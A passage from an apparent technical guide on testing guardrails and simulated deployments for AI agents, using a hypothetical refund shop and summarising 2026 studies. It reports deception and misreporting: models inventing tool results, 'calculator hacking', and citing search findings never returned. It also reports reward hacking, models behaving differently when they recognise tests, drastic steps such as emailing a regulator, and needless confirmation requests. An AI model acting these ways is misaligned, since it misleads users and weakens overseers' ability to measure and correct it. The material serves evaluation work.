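Some disruptions also happen by chance. When a perfect judge picked the better of two attempts by Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, success rose from 57% to 68%. If both attempts were unaided, the second succeeds where the first failed on about 11 questions in 100, and fails where the first succeeded on about as many, which matches the 11 disruptions in the four-group table. MiniMax-M2.1's collapse is far too large for chance to explain, but a team should run its agent twice without any intervention to find out how many "disruptions" occur anyway.

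The shop can't copy the formula unchanged, because the critic is meant to raise the success rate, while the refund rule is meant to stop refunds that the shop shouldn't pay. If a customer talked the agent into one of those refunds, the conversation would count as a success. The shop should therefore calculate d only for legitimate requests and then weigh that harm against the violations prevented.

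### A pilot that rests on few successes

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before switching an intervention on, and switching it on only if p exceeds the threshold by a margin. In their 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, r was 0.12 and d was 0.56.

p* = 0.56 ÷ (0.12 + 0.56) = 0.82

change in success = 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045

The failure rate is above the threshold, so the test favours intervening and predicts a gain of about 4.5 points.

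But d is a share of the tasks that the agent solves unaided, and at a success rate of 10.7% it solves only about five of the 50. The published figures fit three runs of the pilot, or 150 attempts. That would give 16 unaided successes, of which rollback spoiled nine (56%), and 134 failures, of which it rescued 16 (12%). The net gain of seven attempts would be 4.7 points, which matches the gain the paper reports for rollback in the pilot.

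With nine disruptions in 16 successes, a standard 95% interval for d runs from 33% to 77%. The true uncertainty is larger because the successes come from repeated attempts at the same few tasks. If rollback had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 16 recoveries to nine disruptions would occur about 23% of the time.

The predicted gain also isn't an independent forecast, because the formula rearranges the pilot's own counts and so has to reproduce the pilot's result. Testing it means checking whether r and d hold for other tasks. On the full set of 202 tasks, the agent failed 94% of the time, and with the pilot's r and d the formula predicts a gain of eight points. Rollback added only one or two.

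The shop has a different difficulty, because the rule affects so few sessions. A random pilot of 50 sessions out of 10,000 would contain, on average, 0.2 sessions with a would-be denial. By the first-denial rule, nothing changes in the others, so the pilot would almost certainly find no effect. The shop should draw its pilot only from the 40 sessions a week that have a would-be denial.

That still leaves few legitimate customers. If ten of the week's 40 first denials were false, a month yields 40 sessions in which the rule could hurt someone who was owed money. Even if all 40 customers still got their refunds, the true disruption rate could be as high as 7.5% by the rule of three.

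### What agents did after a refusal

Sankar and colleagues ran agents under real enforcement. Their guard checks each tool call against a policy written in Lean, a programming language with computer-checked proofs. They tested five Qwen models on 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from τ²-bench. Each model did every task three times: without the guard, with a guard that returned only a notice that the call had not been executed, and with a guard that also returned the violated rule and a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm.

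| | No guard | Bare refusal | Refusal with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that executed and changed something | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocked calls, including repeats | none | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions among them | none | 620 | 526 |
| Blocked actions that later went through properly | none | 34 | 48 |
| Tasks solved | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The 33 and the 983 measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that enforcement provokes thirty times as many violations as a replay finds. Sankar and colleagues found the 33 by replaying the unguarded sessions through the policy and counting only calls that had executed and changed state. They left out two rules that are stricter than the benchmark's own policy. They also couldn't check afterwards whether a customer had consented, so 33 is a lower bound.

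The 983 and 719 count everything the guard stopped, including calls that would have changed nothing. Together they include 534 calls to tools the agent had no permission to use, 338 changes without the customer's confirmation, 164 calls that only the two stricter rules forbade and 72 faults in the software that connects the guard to the benchmark. The missing confirmation records, at least, have nothing to do with how agents react. A shop that wants its replay to match enforcement has to log the customer's confirmation along with the call.

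When Sankar and colleagues ran the guarded sessions through the policy again, it reproduced all 7,720 of its live decisions. This matches Wu and Gong's result and extends it to sessions with real refusals.

Agents repeated a blocked call and failed again 30% of the time after a bare refusal, and 22% of the time after a refusal with an explanation. On average, they tried each blocked action 1.6 times in total with bare refusals and 1.4 times with explanations. At those rates, the shop's 40 first denials would become about 55 to 63 refusals in the log, even if the agents attempted nothing else that the rule forbids. The shop should count distinct blocked actions separately from attempts, or it will mistake repeated attempts for a rise in violations.

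The agent rarely recovered from a denial. It met the missing requirement and got the action through in 5.5% of cases after a bare refusal and 9.1% after one with an explanation. This is partly because many blocked calls could not be fixed. Of the 1,613 calls the policy denied, 735 could have been fixed with different values, an earlier step or the customer's approval. The rest needed a different tool, repeated something already done or were for something the policy rules out altogether.

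Task success fell by 3.8 points with bare refusals, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007), and by 1.8 points with explanations, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Comparing the two kinds of refusal directly is also inconclusive (p = 0.13). Explanations reduce repeats and help agents recover, but it isn't clear that they reduce the loss in task success.

Chance plays a large part here, because each model did each task only once per arrangement, with some randomness and a simulated customer. The largest model solved 71.2% of tasks with explanations and 75.9% with bare refusals. There were 73 tasks that it solved in one arrangement but not the other. On 51 of those, the guard refused nothing in either arrangement, so the explanations can't have made the difference. Of the other 22, the model solved 13 with bare refusals and nine with explanations, a difference well within chance.

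### Warnings in place of refusals

A team might hope to learn about reactions more cheaply by showing the agent each verdict and executing the call anyway. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, compared notices with gates. Their agents worked through projects in which a user asked for one step at a time. The agent had to carry out each step once, hold back steps whose prerequisites were missing and leave out cancelled ones. The researchers varied how strongly the record of finished and open steps reached the agent. These are the shares of projects that the large model Qwen3-235B completed without an error when it answered without step-by-step reasoning:

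| What the agent received | Projects without an error |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation | 38% |
| An accurate checklist every turn | 55% |
| An instruction every turn, such as "already done" | 84% |
| The instruction, plus a gate that refuses wrong steps | 98% |

In one project the user mentioned a finished step again without asking for it to be redone, and the agent redid it even though the checklist marked it as done. So a trial with notices mostly measures whether the agent obeys notices. The 98% shows little about the agent's judgement either, because according to Zhang and colleagues a program that blindly carried out every request would score 99% behind the same gate. When the large model reasoned step by step, it did better with every kind of notice, and its results with instructions alone no longer differed significantly from its results with the gate.

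Notices also hide the harm that wrong verdicts would do if enforced, since an agent can ignore a mistaken notice but not a mistaken gate. On τ²-bench's airline tasks, whose rules a program can check exactly, a gate raised the large model's success rate from 39% to 54% but changed nothing for a smaller model that rarely broke the rules. On PM-Bench, where the gate has to judge from free text whether an action is due, enforcing that judgement made the smaller model perform worse than it did with only the conversation.

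The notices may also change the agent's behaviour, so the log stops being a record of what it does without the rule.

### Different models, different reactions

In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) gave several agents the same refusal. They asked questions whose answers they had removed from a search index, and had the search tool return a message that it had found nothing reliable. The right response was for the agent to admit that it didn't know.

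When the search tool refused, two smaller Qwen models and Claude Haiku 4.5 said they didn't know for 84% of the questions on average, up from 24% when the tool returned irrelevant passages. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, that share rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%, because they answered from memory, sometimes correctly. Search-R1, a model whose training rewarded only correct answers, searched more often after a refusal and then answered anyway. In 72% of its wrong answers, its reasoning referred to a finding that the tool had never returned.

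The wording of the refusal also mattered. When it also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown", Haiku 4.5 admitted not knowing in 81% of cases instead of 57%. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 responded better to an instruction in the system prompt, the operator's standing text for the model. But when a refusal is mistaken, an agent that complies with it misses a question it would have answered correctly.

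Agents may react differently to "not permitted" than to "nothing found", but the general point still applies to the shop. If a rule denied an order lookup, one model might tell the customer that it can't see the delivery date, while another might make one up. The tool log would look identical in both cases. A new model version can react differently even if the rule stays the same, and the most capable models in this study were among the least compliant, so results from the old version don't carry over.

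### What the approver would have said

If the shop changes the candidate rule from "deny" to "require approval", it also needs to know how supervisors will answer the requests. A dry run can count the requests the rule would trigger, but it can't record any answers because it doesn't send the requests to supervisors.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, an automatic reviewer approved some actions and sent the rest to the participant. The third group set its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending,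 sending, deleting and reading private data.

The group with its own rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. Participants approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that executed in this group, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Someone who read only the rules would have expected much tighter control.

| Group | Overreaching actions put to participants | Approved |
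|---|---|---|
| Approves every action | 238 | 40.3% |
| Automatic reviewer | 308 | 46.1% |
| Own rules | 199 | 66.8% |

The gap between the groups is less certain than the approvals. People in the group that set its own rules saw an overreaching action only if they had chosen "ask" for it, and Yan assigned all the later recruits to that group. The day was also scripted and involved no real money or messages. Approval varied widely by action. Across the groups, 84% to 100% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% to 48% approved a public post about the user's trip.

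The shop's supervisors know more about refunds than these participants did, so the rates are only a rough guide. If the supervisors approved 40% to 67% of improper refunds, between 19 and 32 of the 48 violations would still go through. The reviewers' labels don't show how often supervisors would approve improper refunds, because the two reviewers read each whole file without time pressure, while a supervisor would have a queue. The shop can help estimate this with a rehearsal in which it sends past requests through the real approval screen, mixed with some it knows to be improper, at the pace supervisors would face. Supervisors will probably be more careful if they know it's a rehearsal, so the share of improper requests they approve is likely to be an underestimate.

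### Restarting sessions at the first denial

The shop can estimate the agent's own reactions by continuing the 40 sessions in a simulation. For each session, an engineer restores the records as they stood just before the first would-be denial, gives the agent the refusal message the gateway would send, and lets it carry on with a tester playing the customer. The engineer also continues each session the same number of times with the refund accepted. The difference between the two sets of runs is the estimated effect of the refusal, and the spread within each set shows how much of that difference could be chance.

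Ten runs of each kind make 800 runs but cover only 40 situations, so the shop should add each new week's sessions before it repeats the old ones more times.

For each run, someone should record how often the agent repeated the call, whether it asked for an approval, whether a customer with a valid claim eventually got the money, and what the agent told the customer. Someone has to read the agent's messages to the customer, because a tool log doesn't show whether the agent promised a refund after the gateway had refused it. Testers can also use the same 40 starting points to compare two wordings of the refusal, or an old and a new model.

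However, the tester's patience is made up, and a real customer may leave while waiting for a supervisor, or come back the next day and start a new session. The shop will see this only when it enforces the rule for a randomly chosen share of live sessions.

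## Checking a simulated environment against production

Restarting 40 sessions in a simulation gives the shop figures for repeated calls and lost refunds. Those figures apply to production only if the simulation has enough *fidelity*, meaning that it responds much as the real systems and customers would. To test this, the shop can use the simulation to forecast a rate, write down how it will measure that rate, release the change, and then measure the same rate on real traffic. It has to write down the method before the release because almost any forecast can turn out right if someone can redefine "improper refund" after seeing the results.

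### OpenAI's simulated deployments

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used this approach to forecast how often a new OpenAI model would misbehave in ChatGPT. Their method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and cut off each conversation after that message.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
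3. Search the answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Freeze the instructions for the grader, a language model that labels answers, and count each kind of misbehaviour. The resulting rates are the forecasts.
5. After the release, run the same grader on the new model's real answers and compare.

For the shop, this would mean cutting off a conversation right after the customer writes that order 17 arrived broken, and having a new model generate the next response. The method covers only one response, so it can't show how the customer would have reacted to a different one. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

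The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, and nine concern conduct, such as lying about a tool's results. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, coding sessions and conversations with attached files, so the main results provide little evidence about agents that make many tool calls.

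The same grader labels both the forecast and the outcome. If it misses a certain kind of lie in both, the forecast and measured rates can agree even though both are too low. The comparison therefore tests the simulation, but the labels need a separate check.

The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

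### Right direction, wrong size

In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, or 92%. OpenAI's older method, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, predicted seven correctly. Three of its six misses concerned extremism, where the prompts produced no failures in any model and so gave no direction. With only 13 cases, a standard 95% interval for the simulation's accuracy runs from about 67% to 99%. Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for about 84% of the large changes.

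The sizes were less accurate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. Forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some kinds of misbehaviour are dozens of times more common than others, so a forecast that just repeated last period's rates would probably correlate strongly too.

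For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than a forecast that repeated last period's rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better on average (p = 0.66). Many rates had hardly changed, so last period's rates were already good forecasts for them. The simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine.

Williams and colleagues think large changes matter most for a release. But before the release, developers know only which changes the simulation predicts. In eight categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from the previous model's production rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the production rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, per 100,000 answers.

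| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

*Calculator hacking* means that the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the production rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Anyone who relied on the forecast would have thought the problem had nearly gone away, when it had about tripled since the previous period. Using the previous period's rate as the forecast would have been more accurate.

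The simulation was better at finding the behaviour than at estimating its rate. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later simulated that release, their automatic search found it. A team can therefore learn from a simulation that a failure exists without learning much about how common it will be.

The corrections show why the registration was useful. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found that they had entered one of the previous model's rates as 74 instead of 267.7. This error had made last period's rates look like a worse forecast than they were, and correcting it raised the p-value of the registered comparison from 0.20 to 0.66. They also corrected an error in the difficult-prompts forecasts. The simulation still did better than those forecasts (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues don't count this result as confirmation because they made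 the correction after the outcomes were known.

### Environment or traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment behaves differently from production, or because users of the new model ask for different things than users of the old one did. Williams and colleagues separate the two by running GPT-5.4 in the simulator twice, once on conversations from GPT-5.2's time and once on conversations from its own. The forecast's error is then a product of two ratios:

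forecast ÷ production rate = (simulated rate on old traffic ÷ simulated rate on new traffic) × (simulated rate on new traffic ÷ production rate)

The ratio in the left-hand brackets measures the change in traffic, since both runs use the same model and simulator. The ratio in the right-hand brackets measures the difference between the simulator and production, since the model and traffic are the same.

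Two errors in a forecast can cancel each other out. Suppose the simulator produces half as many improper refunds as production would, but it runs on last month's requests, when customers asked for large refunds twice as often as they do this month. The forecast for this month will be exactly right, but it will be wrong as soon as either error changes in size.

For GPT-5.4, the largest forecast errors came mainly from the simulated environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to draw answers from the model and the software used in production, which they have since fixed.

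The full split requires the new model's production record, which doesn't exist before the release. But a team can test the environment at any time by running the *current* model in the simulator on that model's recent production conversations. The team already knows what the model did in them, so any difference beyond chance comes from the simulator.

Such a check would have exposed the problem with harassment. The simulator's rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6 per 100,000, while the production rate was 56.0. Its forecast for GPT-5.4 was also too low, at 36.5 against an actual 63.4. Repairing the simulator is safer than scaling its forecasts in proportion to its earlier error, because scaling can make a forecast worse. Scaling would have improved the forecasts for harassment, from 36.5 to 54.4, and for hate, from 25.1 to 31.2 (the actual rate was 39.0). But it would have moved the forecast for sexual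 content from 92.1 to 81.4, further from the actual 110.2.

The fixed bias matters less when a team compares two simulated rates, because a simulator that undercounts both by a third can still show which is worse. The 92% figure for direction comes from such comparisons, in which both the old and the new model were run in the simulator.

The choice of conversations also matters. For the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues concluded that they should probably have used only the most recent conversations. When they tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. A supplier without access to a customer's logs can therefore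 get a rough forecast from older public data, but a less accurate one.

### A tool simulator for coding sessions

The chat results involve few tools. To test a harder case, the researchers took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own employees had used its coding agent, Codex. A session can contain hundreds of tool calls that read and change files, and letting an unreleased model repeat them on live systems could cause the very damage the test is meant to forecast. They therefore had a language model invent the tools' replies, as in Gecko, and gave it four aids:

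- the original session, so that an identical call gets an identical reply and a temporary failure occurs again
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in an isolated container where the simulator can run commands and return real results
- a searchable database of past tool calls and their replies
- read-only access to network services

GPT-5.5, the new model, then continued sessions that GPT-5.4 had begun. A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, saw the shared beginning and two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid helped on its own. The researchers also alternately improved the simulator's and the judge's instructions over eight rounds, so the final judge was not easy to fool.

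### Why looking real isn't enough

A judge looks for anything implausible in one session at a time, so it can't check how often things happen across thousands of sessions, which is what a rate depends on. If the shop's payment provider times out on 2% of refunds and the simulated provider never does, every simulated session may look normal, but an agent that responds to timeouts by refunding the customer twice would appear harmless. Williams and colleagues mention that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, which is one reason they give their simulator the original session.

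A plausible reply may also be wrong about the one fact that matters. The invented reply that accepted the $620 refund would have convinced any judge who didn't know that the shop had already repaid $150 in April.

The evidence suggests that making a simulated environment more realistic doesn't always change how a model behaves in it. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave a simulator real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Its sessions were then judged the more realistic in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6%. The measured rate of *reward hacking*, in which a model satisfies a test without doing the task properly, didn't change significantly.

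A better check on the tool simulator is to run GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions and compare the misbehaviour rates with production. According to OpenAI, the rates matched "just about, within error bars". This supports the simulator more than the 49.5% figure does, because it tests the quantity the team wants to forecast. But it covers only the current model, and a new model may take a different path through the code, where the simulator can rely less on the original session.

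### When the model recognises a test

A simulation can also mislead when the agent works out that it's in one. Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways for GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify a session as real use or a test. They also had monitors search the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested, and for *metagaming*, any reasoning about how someone oversees or grades the work.

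| Share of sessions | Production | Simulated deployment | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The separate copy classifies the session as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The reasoning mentions a test of the model's conduct | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| The reasoning contains metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The traditional evaluations ranged from mathematics problems to scenarios that tempt a model to scheme. The copy recognised nearly all of them, often from the format, such as an exam-style question. The 5.38% for production consists of false alarms, mostly caused by users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. A team that finds 5% in its simulation therefore needs the production figure to interpret the result.

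Recognition biases a measured rate if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Let q be the share of simulated sessions in which it does, a its misbehaviour rate in those sessions and b its rate in the rest. Then

measured rate = q·a + (1 − q)·b

Suppose the shop's agent pays improper refunds in 2% of the sessions it believes are real and 0.2% of those it believes are tests, and it suspects a test in 80% of simulated sessions. The simulation will show a rate of 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 2%, or 0.56%, while the rate in production will be close to 2%. Running more simulated sessions won't close this gap, because it will only give a more precise estimate of the 0.56%.

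The bias can also go the other way. In the hacking exercises Anthropic disclosed in July, a model that mistook a real company for part of the exercise had less reason to hold back. So a team can't assume the true rate is higher than the measured one.

Nobody can directly observe q, the rate at which a model recognises tests. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rate at which a model says it is being tested gives a lower bound, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it. The rate at which it can identify tests when asked is probably closer to an upper bound, because it may never consider the question unprompted. For the traditional evaluations, the two bounds are too far apart to give a useful estimate of q. In simulated deployments, even the upper figure is about 5%, the same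 as in production, which is the main advantage of starting from real conversations.

### Making coding environments more realistic

Petri is an open-source tool in which one model tests another by inventing a scenario and the tools' replies. Ahlqvist and colleagues tried two techniques to make its sessions harder to recognise as tests. In *critique refinement*, the testing model drafts several versions of each step, a copy of the tested model criticises them, and the most realistic version is used. The second technique runs the tested model inside the real software of a coding agent, such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tool definitions match those in actual use.

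A copy of the tested model compared each test session with a real one and ranked the two by realism. The figures are the share of comparisons in which it ranked the test session higher, so 50% would again mean it couldn't tell them apart.

| Technique | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Critique refinement, all scenarios | 10% → 26% | 1% → 6% |
| Real agent software, coding scenarios | 9% → 21% | 0.1% → 3% |

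Both techniques help, but most simulated sessions still look less realistic than real ones, partly because the scenarios are unusual. Few programmers ask an agent to sabotage a competitor, for example. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore also started simulated sessions from the first message of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each with the original. Even with the same task, neither technique alone reached 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or the newer Opus 4.8. The invented surroundings must have made these sessions recognizable as simulations.

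The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, even though OpenAI's 49.5% looks far better. OpenAI's simulator started with a real session and generated only the tools' replies in the last part of that session, while Petri generates the entire session. This difference is a reason for a team that has its own logs to start from recorded sessions.

Making the sessions more realistic also changed the results. Sonnet 4.6 misbehaved more in the refined sessions, often by going along with harm hidden in routine work. GPT-5.5 misbehaved less, largely because the refined sessions no longer contained the blunt provocations that had led it to take drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator. Its sessions also strayed further from the behavior the test was meant to examine. A lower rate of misbehavior in a more realistic test can therefore mean that the test no longer measures that behavior.

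Tests before release can miss serious misbehaviour. Anthropic admits in its assessment of its cybersecurity incidents that it had no warning from its audits of misalignment as severe as the incidents showed. It has since added tests for such misalignment, including a hacking exercise misconfigured so that it has no permitted solution.

### Simulated customers and real ones

OpenAI's method doesn't need simulated users because the simulation stops after one answer. A shop that wants to see how a conversation continues after a refusal needs a stand-in for the customer, usually another language model.

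Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how much simulated customers distort an agent's test results. They had 451 people and 31 language models play the same customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, always with the same agent. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

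The simulated customers were easier to serve. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0%. Models tended to supply names and order numbers at once, whereas a person might write only that they need help with a return. The models also pushed back less when the conversation went badly. This matters for a refund rule because a model may politely accept a refusal that a real customer would argue with.

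Here too, simulators that behaved more like people were not always more accurate. GPT-5.1 behaved more like people overall than GPT-4o did, but it was worse at reproducing the agent's success rates. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and averaged the gap between the agent's success rates with people and with the simulator. The gap was 17.2 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 9.6 for GPT-4o. Different groups of people differed by 8.1 points, so by this measure GPT-4o was nearly as good a stand-in as another group of people. Instructing a smaller model to imitate the human habits more closely made some of its habits more human but widened its gap from 18 to 29 points.

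*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) found a similar gap of 15.1 points for participants in the United States. Changing only the model that played the customer, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, moved the agent's success rate by nearly nine points. The simulated customers made the agent look too weak on hard tasks and too strong on moderately difficult ones, according to the summary of these results in *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026). Such errors can cancel in an overall average, so a shop should compare easy and difficult requests separately. Caban adds that agreement among reviewers doesn't show that the simulation is realistic, since they may all be judging the same distorted conversation correctly.

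A flawed simulation can still be good enough to choose which versions of an agent to try on real customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank does this for the agent that handles its customers' cards. For each of four released versions, they compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones, and the versions' average scores in simulation were highly correlated with their average scores in production. With only four versions, however, a random ranking would have a 1 in 24 chance of being exactly right.

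The live trials are stronger evidence. After screening models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations, Nubank tested the one it chose on customers, and the share who finished without asking for a person rose by 8.82 percentage points. An earlier trial also showed large gains, but the new agent handled a wider range of requests than the old one, so the gains can't all be attributed to the simulation. Neither trial shows how many good versions the simulation rejected, because those never reached customers.

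### A check for the refund agent

The shop should start with its current agent and a recent week in which neither the agent nor its instructions changed. From that week, it should take every session in which a customer asked for more than $500 back, perhaps 200 in all. It should select sessions by the customer's request rather than the agent's action, because the agent doesn't propose the same refund every time. If the shop reran only sessions that had ended in a would-be denial, the number of would-be denials would drop by chance alone.

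An engineer restarts each session from the customer's request, with the records as they were at the time, and lets the agent act until its next message to the customer, so this part needs no simulated customer. Before the run, the shop writes down what it will compare and how large a difference it will accept.

| Compare with the production record of the same turn | Mismatch that should stop reliance |
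|---|---|
| Sessions with a would-be denial | A difference too large for chance: don't use simulated rates to decide about the rule |
| The payment system's replies, including rejections and timeouts | A kind of reply is missing: don't use the simulator to predict what the agent does after it |
| What the agent tells the customer about the money | False promises are clearly rarer or more common: don't use it to compare refusal messages |
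| How often the agent's reasoning mentions a test | Clearly more often than in production: don't treat a low rate of misbehaviour as reassuring |

Suppose 30 of the 200 sessions had a would-be denial in that turn in production. If the simulator is accurate, there is less than a 1 in 20 chance that the rerun's count will differ from 30 by more than about 14. A count of 25 is therefore no cause for concern, but a count of 12 means that the simulator can't reproduce even the results the shop already has. In that case, the shop should not trust the simulator's forecasts for a new model or a new refusal message until someone finds the cause. After a repair, the shop should repeat the check on a different week.

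If the current agent passes, the shop can run the new version on the same 200 openings and record the forecast, with last week's rate as the baseline to beat. For questions about the rest of the conversation, the shop should have people play the customer in some easy and some difficult cases, and check whether they lead to the same choice as the simulated customers. These checks can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and if the shop sees no failures in 200 sessions, it still can't rule out one that affects up to 1.5% of such requests.

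## Testing the switch to enforcement

Managers who have already seen the shadow results can easily bend the standard those results have to meet. For example, nine of the shop's 12 false denials might be refunds that a supervisor had approved by phone. A manager who wants the rule can leave those nine out and report 94% precision, while one who opposes it can count them and report 80%. If the shop requires 90%, whether to enforce the rule depends on how it treats phone approvals, and both treatments are defensible.

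The shop should therefore write its criteria before anyone reads the log. They should cover the lowest acceptable precision, how to count a missing record, which weeks to include, how many labelled denials the shop needs and what it will do if the rule never fires. The managers can change a criterion later, but they should add a dated note with the reason.

### A deployment with criteria set in advance

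*Mechanizing the User's Eye* reports a deployment of this kind. Wei Wu, an independent researcher, runs a system of language-model agents that writes regular digests and analyses. Such a system can turn an internal error into fluent text, and this one once wrote up captured error pages as a "platform crisis". Wu built an *observer*, a program that searches the finished texts for such cases. It applies five fixed rules, and a language model then checks whatever they flag.

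In shadow mode, the observer's verdicts appeared in a separate part of a daily report. In the mode that Wu calls enforcing, they also affected quality scores and could alert a person. The observer blocked nothing in either mode, so "enforcing" meant much less there than it would for the shop's refunds.

Wu set three criteria for the switch before reading the shadow data, and all three had to hold:

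1. No recurring pattern of false alarms remains unfixed.
2. The observer has caught at least one real error, or the shadow period has been quiet.
3. Days without an alarm cost practically nothing in calls to the language model.

The first live run, on 29 June 2026, produced a false alarm. A rule against repeated filler text fired on a star-rating field that about ten sources share, and it would have fired again every day. Wu fixed the problem the same day. The registered shadow period ran from 30 June to 25 July, so all 26 of its quiet days came after the fix. On 24 July Wu found that all three criteria held and decided to switch to enforcement.

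The first enforcing day was 26 July. Wu's rules excluded that day because its record lacked a field for the mode, and the last day of the planned two weeks is missing because the computer was off. On the remaining 12 days, the observer issued no verdicts. With no alarms, precision is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Wu had decided in advance not to present a quiet period as a success. By 5 October, 56 more enforcing days had passed, also without a verdict.

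The quiet days put a loose limit on how often the observer raises false alarms. If the days are independent, 12 quiet days are compatible with false alarms on up to 22% of days, and all 68 are compatible with false alarms on up to about 4%. The quiet days provide no evidence about what the observer would catch. In offline tests, its fixed rules caught all six past errors that Wu had designed them for and none of four new kinds of error.

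Wu's second criterion would be too weak for the shop. A refund rule with a misspelled tool name never fires, so it would cause no false alarms, cost nothing and pass. Wu accepted a quiet period because a quiet observer adds no noise and changing one setting would undo the switch. The shop can also test the rule by planting a refund that it must deny.

The study covers one system, and the person who runs it also built and judged the observer. Anthropic's Claude collaborated on the code and the paper. The study also shows how easily the rules for analysis can be frozen too late. The abstract places the freeze before the enforcing period, but the paper dates it to 31 July, five days after the first enforcing day.

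### What went wrong with the observer itself

Wu also logged ten failures of the observer during the study. Four of them translate directly into tests for the shop.

| What happened | How long it lasted | Test for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Preview runs saved their scores and status in the production record | Until an audit | Preview a rule change, then check that the production log has no new rows |
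| The test suite added invented failures to the score history, about three a day | About two months | Run the shop's automated tests, then search the shadow log for their orders |
| The program never loaded the file with the mode setting, so "on" would have left it in shadow mode | From installation until Wu checked the switch | Read the mode from the running gateway, not from the settings file |
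| Reports stated that verdicts affected the score, but the program added them after it had prepared the scoring, so the scores didn't change | One day | Send a refund that the rule must deny and look for it at the payment provider |

A longer shadow run wouldn't have exposed the unloaded setting, because the program defaulted to shadow mode and so behaved correctly without the file. The late verdicts were also invisible in shadow mode, where verdicts aren't supposed to change any score.

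Tests can have the same kind of fault. In Wu's system, an alarm for a complete failure of the language model searched for a phrase that the monitored program had never written. The alarm's test passed anyway because the test supplied the phrase. The shop should therefore have a tester play the customer and let the real agent propose the refund through the real gateway. An engineer who writes the call by hand may use a tool name or format that the agent never uses.

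### One refund that must fail and one that must succeed

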